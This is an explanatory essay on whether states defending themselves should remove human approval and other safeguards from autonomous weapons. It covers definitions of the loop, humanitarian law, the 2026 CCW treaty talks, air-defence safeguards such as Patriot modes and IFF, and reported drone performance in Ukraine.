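# Should defenders switch off the safeguards on their autonomous weapons when adversaries ignore the rules?

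## What the question asks and which rules an adversary could ignore

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces use safeguards, which are limits, checks or human decisions meant to stop such a weapon from attacking the wrong target. The best-known safeguard is the requirement that a person approve each attack. Some Western officials now argue that their forces must be able to attack without this approval because the enemy will do the same.

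In a May 2026 interview for the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, said that he always insists on a human in the loop, but that a force must be able to take the human out "when required, because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A senior British military official warned in a lecture in December 2025 that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict. Other NATO countries are debating whether to relax the requirement for a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The British Strategic Defence Review of 2025, quoted by a member of Parliament in a Commons exchange on Westminster Brief, makes the milder claim that Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards".

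The argument's strength depends a lot on what "the loop" means, who counts as a defender, and which rules the adversary is said to ignore.

### The human in, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. Remotely operated drones usually work this way. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, the human operator of such a drone may make all the decisions about targeting and the use of force, so having nobody on board does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon.

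A weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at an incoming missile, while a crew member can order it to hold fire. Phalanx went to sea around 1980, which shows that an autonomous weapon need not contain what people now call AI.

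When the human is out of the loop, the weapon fires and nobody can approve or stop the individual attack. Some homing missiles work this way. Carns himself mentioned existing British weapons "where missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them", and if such a missile has no link back to its launcher, nobody can call it off. A person still decided to launch it, but that person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, which is how Anews describes the general problem.

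Under the definition above, the naval gun and the missile are autonomous, but the remotely operated drone is not. "Taking the human out of the loop" can therefore describe two different steps, and Carns's wording would cover either. A force may stop requiring human approval but keep someone at the console with a stop button, or it may remove the stop button too. The first step preserves some chance of catching a mistake, if that person has enough time to see it.

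States have not agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, described the definition as increasingly politicised and thought a universal one unlikely, since each party prefers wording that suits its perceived interests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same definition as the one above, and it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), gives a working description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without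 intervention. The experts accepted that wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

Because definitions differ, a government can deny having autonomous weapons while its minister describes one, and both statements can be true. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined these as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", or outside human responsibility and accountability. A missile that picks its own target can fall outside that definition if a responsible officer launched it in suitable circumstances, but it is still an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

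### A defending state and a local defence

For Carns's argument, a defender is a state or force resisting an attack, such as Ukraine today. The word can also mean something much narrower: a ship, base or battery that shoots down incoming missiles or drones. A speaker at a UK House of Lords hearing meant something like this when asking about autonomous systems that might operate "essentially in a defensive capacity without very much human intervention".

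The state defending itself in a war is often not the side defending in a particular place. A Russian air-defence battery near Moscow is a local defence, though Russia is the invader. Ukraine, the defending state, sends drones against oil facilities inside Russia. It also uses the Saker Scout, a drone that, according to the Financial Times, uses computer vision to search for infantry and for 47 preset categories of military equipment.

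The difference is easy to miss in debate because the most reassuring examples of automation come from local defence. A gun that shoots at fast objects flying toward a warship has a narrow class of possible targets, usually over open water. A drone that searches a contested village for infantry has to tell soldiers from the people who live there. Both may be called "defensive" when they serve a country defending itself, but a good case for automating the gun does not by itself justify automating the drone.

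### Which rules?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight a war. It binds every party to a conflict, including the one that did not start it, and it already applies to autonomous weapons without any new treaty. Its basic principles on attacks are these:

- Distinction: a force may direct its attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians.
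- Proportionality: a force may not launch an attack if it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to spare civilians.

In international humanitarian law, "attack" covers violence against an enemy in defence as well as in offence, so a state repelling an invasion owes civilians the same care as the invader does.

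None of these principles mentions a human in the loop, and it is disputed whether they require one. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of its armed forces* says that distinction and precautions call for human judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, says that if commanders have trouble predicting and limiting what a weapon will do, they will also have trouble complying with the rules that protect civilians. Lawyers who spoke to the Financial Times found no British commitment that explicitly forbids removing humans from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, said that removing them could still put heavy pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

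An adversary who removes humans from the decision to strike has therefore not clearly broken international humanitarian law by that act alone. The adversary breaks the law by attacking civilians, or by sending a weapon where it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. It can also break the law with a human approving every strike, as when a pilot bombs a hospital on orders. Evidence that an adversary has automated its strikes is thus at best weak evidence that it breaks the law, and vice versa.

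National policy is a different sort of rule because it binds only the state that adopts it. Britain's policy of 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", but Russia never adopted that policy and so cannot violate it. Read literally, Carns's complaint that adversaries will not care about a human in the loop is mostly that they do not follow a British policy. That is unsurprising and not in itself a wrong. The "common ethical standards" of the Strategic Defence Review are vaguer still, since an ethical standard has no legal force until states put it into law or policy.

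The complaint still has some force. If an enemy fires faster because nobody has to approve the shots, a government may sensibly take that into account when it sets its own policy. A government can also change its policy unilaterally, and Britain began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. No government can change IHL that way. In the Commons exchange, Luke Pollard, answering for the government, called compliance with IHL "absolutely essential", and Carns told the Financial Times that Britain would stick to its strict rules. Neither man claimed that an adversary's conduct would free Britain from its legal obligations.

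The remaining candidate is a treaty on autonomous weapons. An adversary cannot ignore that one, because it does not exist.

### The treaty talks in November 2026

States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 agreement aims to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

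The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Treaty supporters had some momentum beforehand. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formally negotiating a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

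*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 still had a clear majority behind it, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the draft became a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain. That night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and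 both had been removed by half past three.

Løvold's account of who objected to which word deserves some caution, because he plainly wanted a treaty and the decisive sessions were closed. But his main point has support from the chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Thöni did not name the delegations.

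The accounts agree in substance on the result. Løvold gives the final wording as a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"; Yeni Şafak has "develop" instead of "elaborate". Thöni spoke of "the elaboration of an international instrument", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also used "elaborate" when describing the mandate, in remarks Anews reported. The states left the instrument's legal force open. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

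Nakamitsu called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The earlier mandates help a little in judging whether it was progress. In 2021, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". From 2023 their task, in a United Nations document, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Now they are to elaborate the instrument itself. The task has become more definite each time, but the experts still have no mandate to negotiate, and any state can still block agreement. This pace over five years suggests that nobody should plan on a binding rule by the end of 2028, although the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, offers another route.

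The objectors also do not fit a simple division between lawful defenders and lawless adversaries. Russia, the adversary that most worries British planners, did the most to weaken the text, but the United States, Britain's closest ally, also resisted binding rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine is under daily attack and has autonomous weapons of its own, yet it did not think a defender had to resist a common rule. One government's position proves little, though, and a protocol might well permit the drones that Ukraine flies.

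### Two claims

Carns's sentence contains two reasons. "Because our adversaries won't care" is about how the enemy behaves. "When required" refers to moments when a defender cannot fight effectively if a person has to approve each shot. People who repeat the argument tend to treat the two reasons as one, but they can support different conclusions.

An enemy can make human control of weapons difficult without breaking the law. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. Jamming an enemy's military radio links is an ordinary and generally lawful act of war, and a law-abiding enemy would do it too. A saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one, creates a similar difficulty even if every missile is aimed at a legitimate military target.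 By contrast, an enemy who deliberately shells towns is breaking the law, but if it fires slowly from guns whose positions the defender knows, the defender has time for a person to approve each shot in reply.

The first claim to test is that an adversary's lawlessness justifies removing the human from the decision. If it is true, removal is justified even when a person has ample time to decide, and for as long as the adversary keeps breaking the rules, which could be the whole war. The second claim is that the military situation justifies removal, because waiting for a person would harm the defender more than the mistakes that person would prevent. If this is true, removal is justified against lawful and lawless enemies alike, but only for the weapons, places and times where a person cannot keep up.

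## The safeguards on an autonomous weapon and what is lost when each is switched off

Either claim, if true, would justify removing a safeguard, but human approval is only one of many safeguards on an autonomous weapon. A force can also let a person veto a shot, restrict the weapon to certain types of target, confine it to an area and a period, make it query aircraft by radio, set a minimum confidence level for attacking, keep a way to abort, and test the weapon beforehand. These safeguards prevent different mistakes and have different drawbacks, so "disabling the safeguards" could mean any of several acts with very different results.

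### One engagement from detection to impact

Air defence shows the safeguards most clearly, because armed forces automated it decades ago and publish much of their doctrine. The U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation, attack and an assessment of the result. For example, an unknown object may be flying toward an air base that a Patriot battery protects. The battery is an American ground-based unit with a radar, a control station for the crew and several missile launchers.

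Some safeguards are in place before the radar detects anything. Engineers and soldiers have tested the system, and commanders have given the battery a sector to cover and rules on what it may shoot at. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a statement for British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, Moyes (2022) calls control over where and for how long a weapon operates vital to judging its possible effects. A commander may not know which object the weapon will pick, but can find out what is in the area. Time limits matter because that information goes out of date, and a road with no civilians at dawn may be full of them by eight.

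The radar detects the object and records its successive positions, which together make up a track. Tracks can be false. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, describes "ghosting", in which fictitious targets appear on the operators' displays. Operators can catch some of these by comparing the track with data from other sensors.

The system then classifies the object, for example as a cruise missile or a particular model of aircraft. Limits on target type depend on this step. They work well for ballistic missiles, whose flight path is so distinctive that the U.S. Army says the rules for attacking them should be based on trajectory. They are less reliable for aircraft, since both sides may fly the same model. The limits also fail when the classification is wrong. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system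 misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars.

Classification software often gives each object a score, and a confidence threshold determines which scores are high enough for an attack. Suppose a drone's software scores one vehicle 0.95 for "tank" and another 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90, the drone may attack only the first vehicle, but with a threshold of 0.60 it may attack both. The higher threshold saves the farmer if the second vehicle is a tractor, but it lets a tank go if the vehicle is a tank partly hidden by trees. No threshold catches a mistake that gets a high score, and a score of 0.95 can be taken to mean that the software is right 95 times in 100 only if testers have confirmed this in similar conditions.

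American doctrine leaves a similar trade-off to the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) says that during a heavy attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a force may have to accept less certain identification and a greater risk of friendly fire to reduce the risk that an attacker gets through.

The battery also has to work out who the object belongs to. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and a civilian aircraft may not carry the military code. IFF protects a force's own pilots far better than it protects civilians, and it does nothing for people on the ground, so a defending state that switched it off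 would mainly endanger its own side.

When crews have not positively identified an aircraft, they can check whether it is following the agreed routes, heights and times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow them to assume that an aircraft breaking these rules is hostile, which puts friendly pilots at risk if they are lost or their aircraft is damaged.

In the next step, threat evaluation, the crew and the system estimate what the object will hit and when, which also tells them how long they have to decide. A person then approves the launch or has the chance to veto it. For a Patriot engagement, Bertuccelli gives rough times of 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, while the flight time of an Iraqi al-Samoud missile is three to four minutes, according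 to the slides. On these figures, a person could approve a shot at one such missile, but would have less time for each if several arrived together.

Crews can sometimes correct a mistake after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the American order "hold fire" requires crews to stop missiles already in the air from hitting their target, if technically possible. It often isn't possible with a Stinger, a small missile that steers itself after a soldier fires it. Self-destruct is meant to keep a missile or shell that misses from coming down on someone else. If there is time, the crew checks whether the target is still there before firing again.

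| Safeguard | Error it catches | Cost in time or missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A wrong target that a person can recognise | Seconds or minutes per shot; no attack at all if the person is overloaded or the link fails |
| Human veto | The same, if the person notices in time | Little delay, but someone must watch constantly; a mistaken veto lets an attacker through |
| Limit on target type | An attack on a kind of object the commander never meant to hit | No delay; the weapon ignores valid targets that are not on its list |
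| Limit on area and time | An attack where or when the commander has not assessed the risk | No delay; targets outside the area or period escape |
| IFF | Friendly fire on aircraft that answer correctly | A brief query; an enemy who imitates the answer may get through |
| Confidence threshold | An attack on an object the software is unsure about | Hidden, damaged or unfamiliar targets escape, or the weapon must observe them for longer |
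| Abort | A mistake that someone discovers after launch | Needs a working link; a mistaken abort wastes a missile and may let an attacker through |
| Self-destruct | Harm from a missile or shell that has missed | No delay before firing; rules out a late hit |
| Testing before use | Faults that show up in realistic trials | Months before the weapon enters service, but no time in battle |

### Settings that air defences already have

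Crews have long been able to change how much a person does. In manual operation, a soldier with a Stinger finds the aircraft, identifies it by eye and pulls the trigger. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but a human stays in the loop. In its automatic mode, the human is only on the loop and must step in to stop a launch.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for over 35 years, gives the fullest account of these modes. Patriot's designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system meant to shoot down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among more varied traffic, and early studies found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance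 was therefore not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because these engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take part in every step.

Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence what it does. The U.S. Army's manual lists one, an order called "engage hold", which prevents an automatic attack on a particular target while the system stays in automatic mode. But someone has to doubt that the target should be attacked before giving the order.

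Weapons control orders are a separate setting. American forces use three:

- "Weapons hold" is the strictest. Units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- "Weapons tight" is the normal status. Units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile under the rules in force.
- "Weapons free" is the loosest. Units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.

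An unidentified object, such as an aircraft, is off limits under weapons tight but a permitted target under weapons free.

The mode determines whether a person must act before a launch, and the control order determines how much evidence of hostility the launch requires. An automatic battery at weapons tight fires by itself, but only at targets it has identified as hostile. A semi-automatic battery at weapons free needs its crew's approval to fire, but the crew may approve a shot at an aircraft that nobody has identified. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder might be safer facing the automatic battery, depending on what counts as hostile. The American criteria allow commanders to declare an aircraft hostile for failing to give the right code, and if they do, weapons tight will give this pilot little protection too.

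Commanders can set a control order for one area and one period, and can use different orders for aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time. They can also delegate the decision to fire by type of target. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, the smallest short-range units decide whether to fire at cruise missiles and drones, while the decision to attack enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. When a unit needs distant approval, permission can come too late. The U.S. Air Force took all firing decisions away from Patriot units after the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley thought this in essence removed Patriot from combat, because there was often no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile.

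Taking the human out "when required", as Carns wants, is therefore an old practice in air defence. That precedent does not show whether drones that search the ground should do the same, because their targets have no flight path to identify them by.

American doctrine also uses the term "autonomous operations" for a unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters, which has little to do with autonomous weapons. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for firing, still bound by the existing rules of engagement, the last control order and any earlier instructions. A jammed drone has nobody on board to make that decision, so it must either attack without approval or not attack at all.

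### Removing the human and removing the limits

Suppose a force sends a drone to look for tanks in a five-kilometre square of open country for thirty minutes, and a person approves each attack. If the force removes only the approval, the drone may attack the wrong thing, but its mistakes should mostly involve objects that resemble tanks, in that square, during that half-hour. The commander can study the square first and cancel the mission if refugees are crossing it. If the force also adds cars to the target list, lowers the confidence threshold and lets the drone roam until its battery runs out, nobody can predict who is in danger.

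The military situation is rarely a reason for all of these changes at once. Jamming can cut off approval, veto and abort, because all three need a link to the drone. The target list and the threshold are in the drone's software and keep working. The area limit usually does too, although jamming of satellite navigation may leave the drone unable to determine its position. A saturation attack can leave too little time for approval, but it does not make a longer target list safer. The threshold is the hardest case because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff say, a heavy attack may be a reason to accept less certainty. Even then, a force has to justify the lower threshold separately, by comparing the attackers it expects to stop with the mistakes it expects to add.

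An enemy's lawlessness is not a good reason to remove the limits either. An enemy's shelling of towns does not make a car more likely to be a tank or an unknown aircraft more likely to be hostile. It may mean that a missed attacker would do more harm, but that is again a point about the military situation. If anything, removing human approval is a reason to tighten the other limits, because they now have to prevent the errors that the person would have caught.

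In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, proposes dropping the language of loops altogether, partly because it leaves out what people do earlier, when they develop a weapon and plan its use. He also objects that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance. DiNapoli prefers to ask how people keep meaningful control across all the stages. The loop terms are still useful for describing the last step before a shot, as long as nobody takes them to describe the whole weapon.

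### When the human check is only nominal

DiNapoli also objects that "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A person may have a button but no real means of deciding whether to press it, which makes human control nominal. Control is effective if the person has information from sources besides the machine, enough time to use it, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse.

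An operator might have fifteen seconds to approve a shot at what the screen shows as an incoming missile. The symbol, the speed and the predicted point of impact all come from the same radar and software, so if the radar has mistaken interference for a missile, the operator cannot tell from the screen. To catch the error, the operator would need an independent source, such as a second radar, a pilot on the radio or a list of friendly flights, and time to check the screen against it. Without both, the operator is mostly repeating the machine's output, which people tend to trust too much anyway.

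Patriot and some warships can identify objects automatically, and this function is separate from automatic firing. A crew may therefore approve every launch even though the machine alone has classified the targets as hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say automatic identification saves time and work in a crowded sky but can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy.

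The same worry applies when AI only recommends targets. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She said that the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also said that AI in Ukraine had shortened decisions from hours to minutes. A few minutes may be enough to check one vehicle, but far too little for someone supervising several systems at once, the situation she questioned.

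Hawley found much the same with Patriot. The requirement for "positive human control" had never been clearly defined, and officials would say that a system met it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Good training only partly solves this, because people are bad at watching an uneventful screen for hours and then stepping in within a minute. His evidence is mostly his own experience of a single system, but he had described these problems in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootdowns. He also thinks that operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so he does not conclude that people should approve everything.

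Supporters of removing a check are right that little protection may be lost if the check is only nominal. But in that case the promise of a human in the loop already meant little, and a government could instead make the check effective. The US Army tried to do this after 2003 by adding oversight of firing decisions and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short and noted that crews changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. A force that wants effective human control has to prepare for it well before a war, because switching a console from automatic to semi-automatic does not give the crew the experience it lacks.

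## What a defender gains without human approval, and other ways to gain it

A person who approves each attack needs time to look at the target, a working link to the weapon and enough attention for every target that appears. An enemy can take these away with fast weapons, jamming and large numbers of weapons, even from well-informed, well-trained operators. The military case for removing human approval rests on these three problems.

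Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) made a large part of this case in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*. Two of them were US Army colonels, one retired, and the third taught at the Army War College. They argued that an autonomous force decides faster than one that waits for people, so it can beat a better-equipped enemy, and that it can keep fighting when its network fails. They also predicted battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018. In 2025, CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because AI was not good enough. The wrong date is a reason to look at what autonomous weapons have done so far as well as what they might do, though it doesn't refute the argument.

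### Speed

Speed matters most when a weapon arrives soon after the defender first detects it. Suppose a sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it reaches the ship in about 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 28. In that time the ship has to track the missile, launch an interceptor and give it time to get far enough from the ship. A 15-second human review would take up less than a fifth of the time available against the slower missile, but more than half against the faster one.

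An automatic system can use those 15 seconds to fire earlier. Its interceptor meets the missile farther from the ship, and there may be time for a second shot if the first misses. Training can shorten the review, but even an excellent operator needs a few seconds to understand a screen.

Attack drones usually leave much more time. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second needs almost 17 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and a jet drone at three times that speed needs five and a half. Russia is moving towards the faster kind. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, relays President Zelenskyy's statement that internal Russian documents show planned spending for 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit). The spending is $12 billion, according to the headline. A 55% kill rate means that 45% of the jet drones got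 past the defence. This does not show that anyone was too slow to approve a shot, because the drones may have been too fast for the interceptors, or there may have been too few interceptors in the right place.

A defender can often gain time by detecting the attack sooner. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening stations that recognise drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and report them to the army's shared digital map within 12 seconds. A station costs about $500, so a defender can afford to place many of them far ahead of what it is protecting. This helps a city deep inside the country more than a ship at sea or a town ten kilometres from the front.

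The defender can also automate everything except the choice of target. Ukraine's defence ministry says a new interceptor drone automates 95% of the process from launch to the destruction of a Shahed-type attack drone, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. An operator watches the targets in real time and selects one. The ministry says the system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said interceptor drones of all kinds had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026. These claims come from the side that uses the weapons, and his figure does not measure how well the new model works. Still, if the ministry's description is right, most of the time saved comes from automating steps such as launching and steering, which leaves the decision to attack with a person.

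None of this is enough for the ship with 28 seconds. The better alternative there is automatic fire that the commander limits to missiles and drones, in a set area and for a set period, while someone watches and can stop it. How well these limits protect others depends on whether the system can tell a missile from an aircraft, and on who else is flying. Over open water, a small fast object heading for the ship is probably hostile. Over a Ukrainian city, it may be a Ukrainian interceptor, and a cheap drone may carry no IFF transponder to identify it as friendly. Even when the system hits the right target, debris can land on a street.

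In attack, speed also means how many targets a force can strike in a day. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of its campaign in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports the claim and credits AI-assisted systems with part of that pace. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that under American practice a person still makes the final decision to attack. If that was so in Iran, a force can strike very quickly and keep human approval, since many people can approve different strikes at the same time. The number of strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at each target.

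### Jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. The pilot may have found a tank and decided to attack it, then lose the picture when the drone is still a few hundred metres away. If the drone can't guide itself the rest of the way, it will probably miss.

Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video, and software on the drone follows that part of the image and corrects the course. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the same target. UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider this was "quite useful". He said drones can lose their link even without jamming. The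 Hornet, which talks to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

Jamming determines when operators choose the target. They typically do so from 500 to 1,000 metres away, about the range at which Russian tactical jamming tends to work, Ukraine's deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov told Janes. At an illustrative 20 metres per second, the drone then takes 25 to 50 seconds to reach the target. If the link fails during that time, the pilot cannot stop the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target or its crew climbs out to surrender. Artillery crews cannot stop a shell after firing it either, and the drone has only a short distance left to fly.

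A drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selected the target. That person still decides whether to attack and loses only the chance to change the decision afterward. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, works this way. Once a person selects the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack, including the strike.

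### What the hit rates measure

According to the best-known figures, from CSIS, drones that steer themselves hit their target about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that depend on a pilot and a stable link. At those rates, a force needs on average five to ten piloted drones to get a hit, but fewer than one and a half self-steering ones. This roughly fits the finding that one or two self-steering drones can replace eight or nine piloted ones.

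CSIS based these figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. It did not run a controlled trial. CSIS summarizes the gain as making a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That fits a starting success rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The drones are also not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The Decoder's article repeats the CSIS numbers, so it is not a second measurement.

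Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, says AI raises accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%, an improvement of 1.6 to 2.7 times. The two sources differ mainly on how often unguided drones hit, since their figures for guided drones nearly agree. This isn't surprising, because an unguided drone's success depends heavily on the pilot and on that day's jamming. Transformer reports that autonomous weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans. Onboard guidance probably helps an average pilot under jamming a great deal, but helps a very good pilot with a clear link much less, or not at all.

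In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, ran a more uniform test. Seven companies took part, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that the pilots took their hands off the controls for the attack and that each team had up to three attempts. A team passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice, and six of the seven did.

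A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 15% of the time would pass only about 6% of the time. Six passes out of seven are therefore good evidence that most of these drones hit much more often than 15% of the time. But that result is consistent with a true rate of either 65% or 90%. It also doesn't show how much guidance helped, because all the drones had to finish the attack by themselves and no pilots flew the same course by hand for comparison.

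The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The increase could come from the drones hitting more often or from Ukraine flying more of them. Ukraine had a lot of room to add more, since according to CSIS it started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when it built nearly two million drones in total.

All of these figures compare software with a pilot at steering a drone, and none compares software with a person at choosing what to attack. Ukraine can get nearly all of the improvement from 20% to 80% while a person picks every target, although supporters of removing human approval sometimes cite that improvement.

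### Drones that may choose their own targets

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the decision to strike. Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian official, told Business Insider that every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop to a very large extent. CSIS also found in 2025 that people still made the decision, although it expected them to move towards more general supervision later.

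Other reports suggest that the line is less clear. The Financial Times reported that the Saker Scout searches for preset categories of targets by itself. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, but the published footage may not show whether a person had already approved the target.

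Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, falls in between. Ukraine smuggled drones close to the bases in trucks and said it hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN's account of Ukraine's statements, some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. If so, software made the final decision in those strikes. But people had chosen the bases and the routes, and a bomber parked at a military airfield is among the easiest targets in the war to distinguish from a civilian object.

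In an interview made public on 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator mode" two years earlier. Tom's Hardware relays the interview in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He said that the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

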